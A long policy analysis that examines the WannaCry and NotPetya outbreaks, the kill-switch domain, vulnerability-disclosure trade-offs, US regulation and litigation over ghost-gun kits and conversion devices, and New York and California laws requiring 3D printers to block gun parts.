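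Since 2014 several US agencies have decided jointly which flaws to disclose. They consider how widely the affected software is used in the economy and in national security systems, how dangerous the flaw would be if left unpatched, and how badly the government needs the intelligence it could provide. These considerations tend to conflict. As Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, told the Washington Post, a flaw in popular software can give access to more targets, but the potential harm is also wider. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) complains that the NSA seems to have used this process for EternalBlue only after it could no longer prevent the leak.

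Outsiders cannot weigh the intelligence from EternalBlue against the damage, because the NSA has not published what it learned. But the risk of keeping an exploit grows with time. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals it or independently finds the same flaw, the five-year chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. At 10% a year, it is about 41%. The true rate is unknown, but the NSA had lost large collections of secrets to Edward Snowden and allegedly to Martin within a few years, so 5% may be too low for that period.

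This supports reviewing each retained flaw regularly, and disclosing it sooner if an agency cannot protect its tools. Smith wanted governments to go further and agree not to stockpile flaws, as part of what Microsoft called a Digital Geneva Convention. Russo doubts that intelligence agencies would accept this and expects any agreed definition of a cyberattack to be too vague to restrain spying. Williams objects that nobody can enforce such a treaty without a reliable way to tell who carried out an attack.

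## How WannaCry was stopped and what came after

WannaCry began spreading at about 8 a.m. GMT on Friday 12 May 2017 and reached more than 150 countries, according to BBC News' *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry ransomware attack*. Estimates of the number of infected computers usually range from 200,000 to 230,000. The security company Kryptos Logic, which ran a server that infected machines contacted, suspects that the lower figure came from its own data. If so, that figure includes many computers that WannaCry infected but did not encrypt, because the server began counting after the worm had stopped encrypting most new victims.

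The National Audit Office found that WannaCry locked staff at 34 English hospital trusts and 595 general practices out of their computers. It disrupted another 46 trusts that it did not infect. Some of these shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because they received no central advice in time, and others were disrupted because they shared records with an infected trust. Five trusts sent some emergency patients elsewhere.

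NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments between 12 and 18 May, excluding follow-up outpatient appointments. It estimated the total at about 19,500, based on the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. No NHS organisation reported that the attack had harmed a patient, but trusts had to recognise and report such cases themselves.

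### The unregistered domain

When WannaCry started on a new machine, it first tried to contact a web domain with a long, random-looking name. It quit if a server answered, and otherwise installed itself, encrypted the files and attacked other machines.

Nobody owned the domain until Marcus Hutchins registered it that afternoon. Hutchins, who worked for Kryptos Logic, gave his own account in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), published under his blogging pseudonym. He got a copy of the worm, saw it look for the domain, and bought the domain. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year to count infected machines and look for ways to disable the programs controlling them, but he didn't yet know what registering this one would do.

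A colleague first told Hutchins that registering the domain had set off the encryption, while another researcher wrote online that the registration had stopped it. Hutchins settled the question by running the worm on a test machine. It did nothing when the domain was reachable, but encrypted the machine when the domain was blocked.

Salim Neino, the head of Kryptos Logic, told Congress that the company found the domain at about 10 a.m. Eastern time, or 3 p.m. in Britain (Neino (2017), in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*). The worm had therefore spread freely for about six hours. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m., but new infections were probably mostly harmless by then. The domain came to be called the kill switch, and the auditors date it to that evening, perhaps because researchers did not understand it until then.

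Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated test system that may answer every web request itself. A program can therefore check for a sandbox by requesting a domain nobody owns, and quit if it gets an answer. Another malicious program, Necurs, requested five random domains for this purpose. WannaCry always requested the same one, so registering that domain made it respond everywhere as if it were in a sandbox.

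The kill switch did not unlock files that WannaCry had already encrypted or fix the flaw in Windows. It worked only on machines that could reach the domain. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks after the outbreak, warns that some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked the domain, presumably because they took it for part of the attack. Attackers also tried to knock the company's servers offline by flooding them with traffic. If they had succeeded, WannaCry would have started encrypting new victims' files again.

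Altered versions of WannaCry appeared within days. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes one that checked for a different domain, which the firm registered by 15 May. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Released Guidance for WannaCrypt* mentions reports of a version with no domain check. Kryptos Logic found that the versions with new domains hardly spread, because researchers registered the domains quickly and many organisations had strengthened their defences. It thought somebody with basic skills had edited the original program, and removing the check would have been just as easy.

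The domain check that stopped WannaCry was part of WannaCry's own code, so it gave no protection against other programs that used EternalBlue, such as Adylkuzz. Shutting down one criminal service built on an open-weight AI model would have the same limitation, since anyone could build another with the same weights.

### How many infections did it prevent?

Kryptos Logic estimated that the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in about two weeks. It counted contacts with the kill-switch domain and tried to remove those from researchers, web browsers and attacks on its servers. This left about 727,000 internet addresses that probably belonged to victims. Many machines in an office can share one address, so the company used the number of daily contacts from each address to estimate how many infected machines were using it. It assumed that an infected machine would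 contact the domain whenever it restarted, one to three times a day.

The 14 to 16 million contacts come to about 20 for each address, or between one and two a day. A single machine restarting at the assumed rate could produce that many, so the average does not prove there were millions of victims. But some addresses sent tens of thousands in a day, which suggests large networks with many vulnerable machines.

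Repeated attacks on the same machine also inflate the total. After the kill-switch domain was registered, WannaCry quit on a newly attacked machine without installing itself, so an older infection nearby could attack that machine repeatedly. Without the kill switch, the first attack would have encrypted it. But the machine would then have attacked others, and the number of contacts leaves out those later victims.

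The company's separate estimate, that WannaCry entered two to three million machines without encrypting them, is therefore more useful, though still uncertain. Three weeks later, Neino testified to a figure of at least 10 to 15 million machines, based on 60 million blocked attempts in the first month. He also said WannaCry might have affected one to two million systems before the registration, whereas the company had earlier reported a few hundred thousand disrupted systems. By December, Kryptos Logic's end-of-year review, *WannaCry* (2017), counted about 900 million contacts but acknowledged that it could not convert this into a number of machines.

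The NHS evidence is smaller but easier to interpret. Between 15 May and mid-September, officials found another 21 trusts whose systems had tried to contact the domain but whose staff had not been locked out. Some of these trusts may have been testing their security. If all 21 had real infections, the kill switch protected at least 21 trusts and came too late for 34. It may also have protected others that WannaCry would have reached from those 21.

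The kill switch gave organisations more time to install the patch, but it made the worm quit silently, which removed the most obvious warning that they needed it. Many owners did not know that their machines were vulnerable. Kryptos Logic describes an organisation with a single infection on 18 May and nearly 150,000 contacts in total a week later, and guessed that at least 15,000 machines were involved. On 8 and 9 June, the company blocked about 275,000 attempts at a hospital on the US east coast, and Neino thought the hospital still did not know.

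### Emergency measures

On the day of the outbreak, Microsoft offered everyone a patch for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003, which it otherwise supported only under special contracts. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) calls this step "highly unusual". The patch probably prevented few WannaCry infections on XP. When Kryptos Logic tested the worm, it eventually infected Windows 7 machines, but XP machines either resisted infection or crashed. *WannaCry ransomware attack* cites a Kaspersky study in which Windows 7 accounted for 98% of affected computers and XP for less than 0.1%. The XP patch was still worthwhile because XP had the same flaw and another attacker might have exploited it more reliably.

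Organisations that could not patch at once could block port 445, the main channel through which Windows receives file-sharing requests, at their outer firewall. This kept WannaCry from coming in directly from the internet. It did not stop the worm from spreading once inside, unless administrators also blocked the port between their own machines. That would interrupt ordinary file sharing, so Microsoft (2017) suggested it only for a very short time.

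Switching off SMBv1 stopped the exploit but left newer versions of the file-sharing protocol working. Some old equipment supported only SMBv1 and would lose its connection.

Disconnecting a machine or a whole network protected it without any knowledge of the flaw, but could cause much of the same disruption as the attack. English NHS trusts that cut themselves off could not receive outside email. On 14 May, NHS England and NHS Digital emailed all trusts advising them not to pay the ransom, but some never received it. Staff shared information by WhatsApp instead.

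### NotPetya

On 27 June, 46 days after WannaCry appeared, another worm struck Ukraine. It resembled an older ransomware program called Petya, so researchers named it NotPetya. Microsoft saw it on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and found infections in another 64 countries.

NotPetya arrived through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Firms in Ukraine used the program for tax reporting, and multinational companies caught the worm through their Ukrainian subsidiaries (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*). NotPetya demanded a ransom, but its creators had included no way to restore the files. Microsoft concluded that they had meant to destroy data.

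NotPetya included EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, EternalRomance. The March patch fixed the flaws that both exploits used. But the worm also stole the login details of people using an infected machine. If one of them was an administrator with rights over other computers, NotPetya could copy itself to those computers and use Windows' ordinary remote-management tools to start running there. The patch could not prevent this, because the other computers accepted what appeared to be a valid login.

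One unpatched machine could therefore expose patched ones. Suppose NotPetya enters a network of 1,000 computers through a machine with no useful logins, and 30 of the others lack the patch. If each of those 30 has a 5% chance of having a suitable administrator logged in, the worm has a 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, chance of finding at least one. It can then use that login on the patched machines. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* describes an organisation that had patched 97% of its machines but was still infected throughout its network. Patching the remaining 3% might not have prevented this, since the M.E.Doc update could have put NotPetya directly on a patched machine with an administrator logged in.

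In the cases Microsoft investigated, NotPetya spread more through stolen logins than through the exploits. The company thought this was probably because so many organisations had rushed to install the March patch after WannaCry. The worm's design could also explain it. A later technical analysis by Microsoft (2017) found that NotPetya tried the exploits on a target only if its other methods had failed, so it would have used stolen logins more often than the exploits even if nobody had installed the patch since May.

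Organisations had six weeks between the outbreaks to patch, and owners of XP machines now had a patch to install. Nobody measured how many of them patched. NotPetya reached fewer computers than WannaCry, but this cannot be attributed to patching alone, because NotPetya searched mainly within the networks it had entered, whereas WannaCry also attacked random addresses across the internet.

The table compares the effect of the main measures on each threat.

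| Measure | WannaCry | Other programs using EternalBlue | NotPetya with stolen logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering WannaCry's domain | Stops versions that check it | No effect | No effect |
| Antivirus update for WannaCry | Stops versions it recognises | Little or no effect | No effect |
| March patch | Stops the break-in | Stops the break-in | No effect |
| Switching off SMBv1 | Stops the break-in | Stops the break-in | No effect |
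| Blocking file-sharing ports between machines | Stops the spread | Stops the break-in | Hinders the spread |
| Restricting administrator logins | No effect on the break-in | No effect on the break-in | Limits the spread |

After NotPetya, Microsoft (2017) advised customers to install the patch, give accounts only the rights they needed, and divide their networks into separate parts. The last two precautions also limit attackers who don't use leaked exploits, but they take longer than installing an update because an organisation has to change how its staff manage computers.

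### The cost of NotPetya

Crosignani and colleagues collected loss figures from company filings and news reports for eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly. The drug company Merck lost $670 million, FedEx $400 million, the shipping company Maersk $300 million and the food company Mondelez $180 million. All eight together lost about $1.8 billion.

Early totals were lower because companies were still working out their losses. At the end of 2017, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* cited a total of $1.2 billion from the security firm Cybereason and predicted that the true cost would be much higher.

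Crosignani and colleagues used records of who supplied whom to identify the companies' customers, and found that these customers' profits also fell significantly after the attack. They estimated the customers' losses at $7.3 billion, about four times those of the companies hit directly. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most, which supports the view that the attack caused the fall.

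The two figures add up to about $9.1 billion, close to the White House's estimate of $10 billion. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the $9.1 billion leaves out hospitals, government agencies, private companies and every firm in Ukraine, the country NotPetya damaged most.

Not all of this harm should be attributed to the leak of EternalBlue, because NotPetya spread mainly through stolen logins and might have done much of the same damage without the leaked exploits. The exploits may still have mattered in networks where the worm first landed on a machine with no useful login. Nobody has estimated how many networks were in that position, so the harm the leak added remains unknown.

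WannaCry's total cost is even less certain. Kryptos Logic estimated that the worm did billions of dollars of damage in a few hours and could easily have done tens of billions without the kill switch. This is a rough guess, because the company relied partly on what it called "qualitative reasoning" and on companies' reported losses from NotPetya, a more destructive program. The NHS had not calculated its own costs when the auditors reported.

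### Attribution and criminal charges

Suspicion of North Korea began within days of WannaCry. The researcher Neel Mehta noticed that a February 2017 version shared an unusual piece of code with malware linked to the Lazarus group, which many investigators connect to the North Korean government. Kryptos Logic found the match interesting but pointed out that someone else could have copied the code. The NSA blamed North Korea in June with "moderate" confidence. In October a British minister said the British government was "as sure as possible", and the United States formally accused North Korea in December.

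In February 2018, the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Crosignani and colleagues attribute it to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia has denied responsibility, as North Korea has for WannaCry.

In September 2018, the US Justice Department announced charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry and other attacks. It charged two more North Koreans in February 2021. In October 2020, it charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks that included NotPetya. The charges made it risky for the accused to travel to countries that might extradite them, but American police could not arrest them in North Korea or Russia.

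There is no good evidence that any of this reduced reuse of EternalBlue. The NSA's assessment of North Korea came in the same month as NotPetya, and the first charges came more than a year later, after other criminals had also used the exploit. A government that expects to protect its own hackers has little reason to fear an American indictment. Indictments are a greater threat to criminals in countries that cooperate with the United States, but only if investigators can identify them.

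Prosecution also could not stop the copies of WannaCry already running. The worm kept attacking new machines without further instructions, and connections to Hutchins's domain were still increasing in December 2017.

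## Regulating gun kits and parts instead of files

Microsoft could patch the computers that EternalBlue attacked, but no comparable fix protects people from homemade guns. Governments that wanted to limit the harm therefore regulated the things a gun builder has to buy. In the United States this mainly meant kits, which companies advertised, sold by card and shipped like any other product.

A typical kit contained a nearly finished frame or receiver and most of the other parts of a gun. The frame of a pistol or the receiver of a rifle holds the firing mechanism and counts as a firearm under US law even on its own. Sellers left a little of the work on this part to the buyer and argued that it was therefore not yet a frame or receiver. The trade called these unfinished parts "80%" receivers.

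If the sellers were right, they could ignore the main duties in the Gun Control Act of 1968. A business that makes or deals in guns needs a federal licence and must keep sales records. A manufacturer must also put a serial number on every gun. When police recover a gun, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can use the serial number and sales records to trace it from the factory to the first buyer. Before handing over a gun, a dealer must run a background check, which searches government records for anything that bars the buyer from having one, such as a felony conviction.

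Kits probably accounted for most of the ghost guns that American police found. Police sent more than 19,000 ghost guns for tracing in 2021 alone, but Schaufelbühl and colleagues found only 186 cases with printed guns or parts worldwide in almost ten years. Their count would have to be hundreds of times too low to explain the difference.

### The 2022 rule

In an April 2022 rule, ATF expanded its definition of a firearm to include kits that a buyer can "readily" turn into a working gun, and its definition of a frame or receiver to include parts that a buyer can readily finish. The rule took effect that August. WHYY's *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks* reports that sellers had to add serial numbers, run background checks and make sure buyers were at least 21.

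ATF considers eight factors, including the time, skill and equipment required, when deciding whether someone can readily finish a product. Raw material does not count, nor does a rough casting or print that is not yet clearly identifiable as a gun part. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that a company asking ATF to classify a part must also submit any templates, tools and instructions supplied with the part. With the right template, an amateur may take minutes to finish a part that would otherwise take days. ATF also cancelled its earlier decisions that particular unfinished parts were not firearms.

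People who make a gun for their own use, including those who print the frame at home, still don't have to put a serial number on it. The rule affects homemade guns only when they enter the trade. A licensed dealer who acquires an unmarked gun must mark it within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner.

### *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Gun makers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect. A federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, struck it down in 2023, and the Fifth Circuit largely agreed. The Supreme Court let ATF enforce the rule during the appeal and upheld it 7–2 on 26 March 2025.

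In the Supreme Court case *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the challengers argued that the 1968 law could never cover a kit or an unfinished frame, however little work remained. The government therefore only had to show that the law covered some of them. Justice Neil Gorsuch's example was "Buy Build Shoot", a pistol kit from the Nevada company Polymer80. The kit had every necessary part, and a buyer could assemble it in about 20 minutes with common tools.

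Gorsuch reasoned that people often name an object by its purpose before it is finished, as when someone calls an IKEA purchase a table while it is still in the box. The law also treats a starter gun, which fires blanks at races, as a weapon because someone can readily convert it to fire bullets. Assembling the Polymer80 kit took no more time or skill than that conversion.

Justice Clarence Thomas noted in his dissent that Congress wrote "may readily be converted" in its definition of a weapon but not in the clause about frames and receivers. This is a reasonable objection to the rule's coverage of frames sold alone, but a weaker one to its coverage of complete kits. Gorsuch answered that the law requires serial numbers on some other unfinished items, and that ATF had regulated some unfinished frames for decades without complaint from the challengers.

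A law on dangerous AI models would need a similar test. If the law judged a model only as published, a developer could comply by releasing a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, even if users could easily remove that training. A "readily converted" test would cover that model too, but the regulator would have to measure how much work the removal takes.

### The rule since March 2025

The Supreme Court decided only that the 1968 law allowed ATF to write such a rule. It did not decide whether the rule violates the constitutional right to bear arms, or whether ATF could apply it to every product.

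President Trump ordered a review of federal gun rules in February 2025, and gun-rights groups expected this rule to be repealed. But in April 2026 a Justice Department lawyer wrote in an e-mail that the government had "decided to maintain the current definition" of frames and receivers, according to The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule*. The source for the e-mail is Gun Owners of America, a lobby group that wanted the rule repealed and had no obvious reason to invent it. The decision may not be final, because ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated on 7 May, suggests in its section on the rule that a legal review was still going on. *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction* describes one smaller change that ATF has proposed, under which dealers would keep their sales records for 20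 or 30 years instead of indefinitely.

On 17 August 2026, O'Connor ruled against the kit rule again, this time on constitutional grounds. The plaintiffs were the Second Amendment Foundation and Defense Distributed, the group behind the Liberator. O'Connor held that the right to bear arms includes making a gun, so the government had to find similar restrictions in early American law. It cited colonial rules on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that he rejected these because they dealt with accidents and defective products, not with tracing guns or keeping them from criminals.

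O'Connor also found the rule too vague, because a seller can't tell from ATF's eight factors when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. That is a real problem for someone selling a half-finished frame, but it is unlikely to affect the maker of a kit that takes 20 minutes to assemble.

The ruling's direct effect is small. O'Connor barred ATF from enforcing the rule against Defense Distributed and the foundation's present and future members, and only for certain Defense Distributed products, including an unfinished receiver and a build kit. Clements (2026) points out in *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions* that other sellers still have to obey the rule. But if even one company can sell kits by mail without background checks, people who would fail a check can buy from it.

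The Justice Department could also choose to apply such a ruling to everyone, as it did in October 2026 after a different Texas judge struck down federal registration of silencers and short-barrelled rifles. KSAT's *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026) reports that the department did not appeal and stopped enforcing the requirement even against people outside the case. But the department had defended the kit rule in court, according to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026), and the e-mail from April also suggests that it supports the rule.

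State rules are being challenged on similar grounds. In September a federal judge held that Delaware's ban on unfinished frames violates the Second Amendment, and the state asked her to reconsider. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling* quotes her as writing that federal law already defines a frame as a firearm, which indicates that an unfinished frame deserves the same constitutional protection as a gun. Regulators can bring a part under the gun laws by calling it a gun, but under this reasoning that also helps the buyer claim a constitutional right to own it.

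### Counting ghost guns

Federal figures on ghost guns come from police requests for ATF to trace recovered guns. According to the Justice Department, police recovered and reported 1,629 suspected ghost guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, an increase of almost 1,600%. The total for the seven years was 92,702.

Some of the increase must reflect better reporting, but no plausible improvement in reporting could explain all of it. Police may once have listed an unmarked pistol as a gun with a missing serial number, or not tried to trace it because it had none. Suppose, using invented figures, that departments reported 30% of the ghost guns they found in 2017 and 90% in 2023. Better reporting would then account for a threefold increase, and the number of guns found would still have risen about 5.6 times, instead of 17.

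It is harder to tell whether the 2022 rule slowed the increase. The count rose by about 4,300 guns a year from 2017 to 2021 and by about 4,200 a year from 2021 to 2023, although its average growth rate fell from about 85% a year to about 20%. The rule was also in force for only the last 16 months of the second period.

Even a successful rule might not have lowered the count by the end of 2023, because kits sold before August 2022 were still in circulation. If all sales had stopped that month and police then recovered a tenth of the remaining guns each year, recoveries would have taken more than six years to fall by half. The number of new kits sold would be a better early measure, but sellers who did not consider their products firearms had no duty to report sales.

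Kit sales would probably have fallen between 2021 and 2023 even without a rule. Americans bought an unusually large number of guns during the pandemic, and demand later dropped. Licensed US production of ordinary firearms fell by about 35% between 2021 and 2023, according to ATF.

A later fall in the count would also need careful interpretation, because the rule changes what the count includes. A kit pistol with a serial number is no longer a ghost gun, even if it is otherwise identical to one sold in 2021 and has the same owner. The number of ghost guns can therefore fall even if the number of guns does not. The serial number may still help police solve a crime, and the background check may have stopped an earlier buyer.

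City figures look more encouraging. According to court papers in *VanDerStok*, ghost-gun numbers levelled off or fell in several cities after the government adopted the rule, including New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore. Many cities and police chiefs had asked the Supreme Court to uphold the rule, so they had a reason to present such figures. All four cities are also in states that were taking, or had tried to take, their own measures against ghost guns or the companies selling them, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the federal rule.

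A better study would compare states. About a third of them regulate homemade guns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns*, and they did not all start at once. A researcher could compare ghost guns as a share of all recovered guns in states that had just adopted a rule and in similar states that had not. The share is a better measure than the total because it depends less on how many guns police seize in a given year. Mail-order kits would still make the comparison difficult, because a buyer in a state with a strict law can have a kit sent to a friend across the border. The law may therefore appear weaker than it would be if every state had it.

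### Would fewer kits mean fewer shootings?

Police linked nearly 1,700 of the 92,702 recovered ghost guns to homicides or attempted homicides. Even if all these cases had occurred between 2021 and 2023, they would have averaged fewer than 600 a year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted between about 18,000 and 21,000 gun homicides in each of those years, so the recorded ghost-gun cases make up at most 3% of the total. Police never find many of the guns used in homicides, so the true share may be higher, but it is still small enough that ordinary changes in the murder rate could hide the rule's effect.

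Murders in the United States fell sharply in 2023 and 2024, but the kit rule probably doesn't explain much of the decline, since police recovered more ghost guns in 2023 than in 2021.

The benefit also depends on what people do when they can't buy a kit. The challengers in *VanDerStok* objected that most gun crimes involve ordinary firearms, WHYY reports. Their point is more useful as a warning that people may get ordinary guns instead. An adult criminal in an American city can often buy a stolen pistol or ask someone with a clean record to buy one for him. A 16-year-old with no such contacts may have found a mail-order kit much easier to get. The rule probably does most to stop people like him, though those with a 3D printer could still print the parts.

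Printed frames are the closest substitute for kit frames, because the builder can still buy the other parts freely. The Los Angeles Times notes that the federal count does not show whether people are switching, because it does not list printed guns separately. If there were 5,000 fewer kit guns and 3,000 more printed guns, the published figure would fall by only 2,000.

### Suing the sellers

Some cities sued kit sellers without waiting for ATF. The District of Columbia accused Polymer80 of falsely telling customers that its kits were legal there, and in August 2022 a judge ordered the company to pay about $4 million. In May 2023, Polymer80 and its founders agreed to pay $5 million to settle a lawsuit by Los Angeles, and the company agreed to stop selling kits in California without serial numbers and background checks. Polymer80 settled with Baltimore for $1.2 million in early 2024 and reportedly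 closed later that year.

The cities could win these cases without removing any files from the internet, because they only had to stop a company from selling a product. Polymer80 had a registered address and had to deliver its products to customers. The lawsuits resemble the case that closed 321 Studios, the DVD-copying firm, except that 321's customers could get an equivalent program free elsewhere, while Polymer80's had to find another seller or do more of the work themselves.

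The lawsuits also make the federal rule harder to evaluate. Polymer80 was by many accounts the largest kit seller, and the cities were suing it around the time the rule took effect. If fewer people bought kits in 2023, the reason may have been the rule, the lawsuits or the general fall in demand.

### Barrels and ammunition

The European Union's firearms directive controls more parts of a gun. It treats the barrel, slide and bolt as essential components, along with the frame and receiver. Buying any of these parts requires the same permission as buying a complete gun.

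The United States restricts barrels mainly at the border. The Congressional Research Service's *ATF’s Proposed Rules for Firearms Imports* explains that companies may import a barrel that fits both sporting and non-sporting guns only if they use it to build a sporting gun. ATF has proposed to relax this limit. California, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that will require people to buy barrels in person from a licensed dealer starting in July 2027.

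The EU directive also applies the same conditions to buying ammunition as to owning the gun that fires it, and it lets dealers refuse a suspicious sale. Controlling ammunition is useful because shooters use it up. Someone who acquires a gun illegally has to do so only once, but needs to find more cartridges whenever they run out. The control is much less useful against an attacker who plans a single shooting and needs only a few rounds, and people who can buy a gun on the black market can usually buy cartridges there too.

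The FGC-9's designer avoided the European rules on gun parts by using ordinary metal goods in place of a factory barrel. Governments can't sensibly require a licence for goods that plumbers and mechanics buy every day. They could ask shops to report unusual orders, as they do with some chemicals, but an order from one person building a gun would not look unusual.

| What the builder starts with | Does the 2022 US rule apply? | What other control remains? |
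|---|---|---|
| A complete kit that takes minutes to finish | Yes | Lawsuits against the seller |
| A nearly finished frame | Usually | State bans and serial-number laws |
| Raw metal or plastic | No | Few practical ones |
| A home-printed frame and factory parts | No | Barrel controls, mainly in Europe |
| A hybrid design such as the FGC-9 | No | Ammunition controls in Europe |
| An ordinary pistol and a conversion device | No | The federal machine-gun ban |

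### Devices that make a pistol fire automatically

A semi-automatic pistol fires once each time the shooter pulls the trigger. A conversion device is a part a few centimetres long that makes it keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger down. Police recovered 784% more of these devices in 2023 than in 2017, according to Legal Newsline. Like the ghost-gun figure, this one depends partly on whether officers knew what to look for, and a part this small is particularly easy to miss.

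The law on these devices is already strict. Federal law treats a part made solely to convert a gun to automatic fire as a machine gun, even if it is not attached to anything. Congress closed the civilian register to new machine guns in 1986, so an ordinary person cannot legally buy a new device. When the Justice Department stopped requiring registration of silencers in October 2026, it kept the requirement for machine guns.

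However, an inventor who studies a law's wording can sometimes produce the forbidden effect with a lawful part. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the machine gun definition does not cover bump stocks, which use a rifle's recoil to help the owner fire very quickly. The shooter's finger still works the trigger for every shot, so the gun does not fire automatically in the sense Congress used. AmmoLand's *ATF Revised Machine Gun Definition Does Not Go Far Enough* (2026) reports that ATF removed bump stocks from its regulations in May 2026.

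Printed conversion devices pose a different problem because, although they are illegal everywhere in the United States, there may be no seller for the authorities to pursue. Someone with a printer needs only a file, a little plastic and a pistol, which they may have bought lawfully after passing a background check. The same person may make both conversion devices and guns. In one case ATF describes, agents found rifle conversion devices together with printed frames and receivers and a finished printed pistol.

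The remaining option is to regulate the pistol itself. Chicago sued Glock in 2024, arguing that the company kept selling pistols it knew criminals could easily convert. California has since banned dealers from selling such pistols, and New York has also acted against them. In late 2025 Glock began replacing many of its models with a new series that is reportedly harder to convert. The redesign does not affect the millions of older Glocks Americans already own.

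## Requiring 3D printers to refuse gun parts

Someone who prints a gun frame at home may never buy a part that the law treats as a firearm, but they need a printer. In 2026 New York and then California passed laws that could require manufacturers to build printers that check every job and refuse to make gun parts. Neither state requires this yet, and under both laws the requirement can take effect only if officials find that the technology can work.

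### How a printer would recognise a gun part

A design file describes the shape of an object. A program called a slicer divides the object into thin horizontal layers and writes instructions for printing each one. The printer's firmware, its built-in software, then carries out the instructions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes two ways to check for gun parts. The firmware could examine the instructions as they arrive, or the printer could accept jobs only from one approved slicer, which would examine the design first.

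A check in the slicer is probably easier to build, because the slicer reads the design file, which contains the whole shape. Firmware receives a long list of movements and would have to reconstruct the shape from them, often on a cheap processor. A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups, quoted in the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), says printers are not powerful enough to do this themselves, so printer owners would have to send every design to the manufacturer's servers, including designs for medical devices or unreleased products.

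The simplest check looks for exact copies of known gun files, and any change to a file defeats it. A better one compares an object's dimensions and other features with those of known gun parts and refuses anything similar enough. The Los Angeles Times reports that Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, compared this to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photo. Software trained on examples of gun parts and ordinary objects might recognise a gun part that is not in any library, but its mistakes would be harder to predict.

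Some products already exist. One, 3D GUN'T, compares design files with a database of gun parts, according to *Daring AM Software Advances Aim to Curb Illegal 3D Printing of Firearms*. An employee of Physna, which makes shape-search software, says the method is "ready to be applied to this problem". His company would benefit from the new laws, and finding similar parts in a factory's catalogue is easier than detecting gun parts because nobody in the factory is trying to hide a part from the software. Staff of the Public Safety committee could not find any performance standards for gun detection.

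### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. The text, New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026), gives state agencies 90 days to convene a working group that includes experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence and gun regulation. The group then has a year to recommend minimum standards, and the state's criminal justice division has another nine months to write rules. A year after the rules come out, it becomes illegal to sell or deliver a printer without blocking technology.

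If everyone uses all the time allowed, the sales ban will begin in late May 2029. It could begin sooner if the work goes faster. But if the group finds that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write any rules until the group reverses that finding.

New York's definition of a printer includes computer-controlled milling machines, such as Defense Distributed's Ghost Gunner. Someone with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence may buy an unblocked machine if the attorney general approves. The law sets a penalty of $5,000 per product, but only for members of the gun industry. The attorney general would have to ask a court for an injunction or restitution against an ordinary printer company.

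According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, the state may also build a library of gun files and scans of seized guns for companies that develop the software. The state has just made it a crime to share such files with most people, and it may end up with one of the largest collections of them. The division must protect the library from misuse, although a leak would probably do little harm if most of the files were already online.

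### California's law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, AB 2047, on 26 September 2026. It makes the state wait for a technical standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check by 1 July 2027, and every three months after that, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If ASTM publishes one and it shows that blocking is feasible, the department has up to 24 months to issue rules. The sales restriction begins a year later.

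The Public Safety committee had heard in June that ASTM would not publish a standard until a few months before September 2028. If the department accepted a standard in July 2028 and took the full two years to make its rules, the restriction would begin in July 2031. If ASTM has not published a standard by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking for one, and the restriction may never begin. ASTM works by consensus, so printer makers who take part and dislike the rule have little reason to hurry.

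| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether blocking is feasible? | A working group of experts | The Department of Justice, from an ASTM standard |
| Time allowed for writing rules | Nine months after the group's recommendations | 24 months after the department's finding |
| Start of the sales ban | One year after the rules | One year after the rules |
| What if nobody shows that blocking is feasible? | The state waits | The department may stop checking after 1 July 2029 |
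| Does the law include milling machines? | Yes | No |

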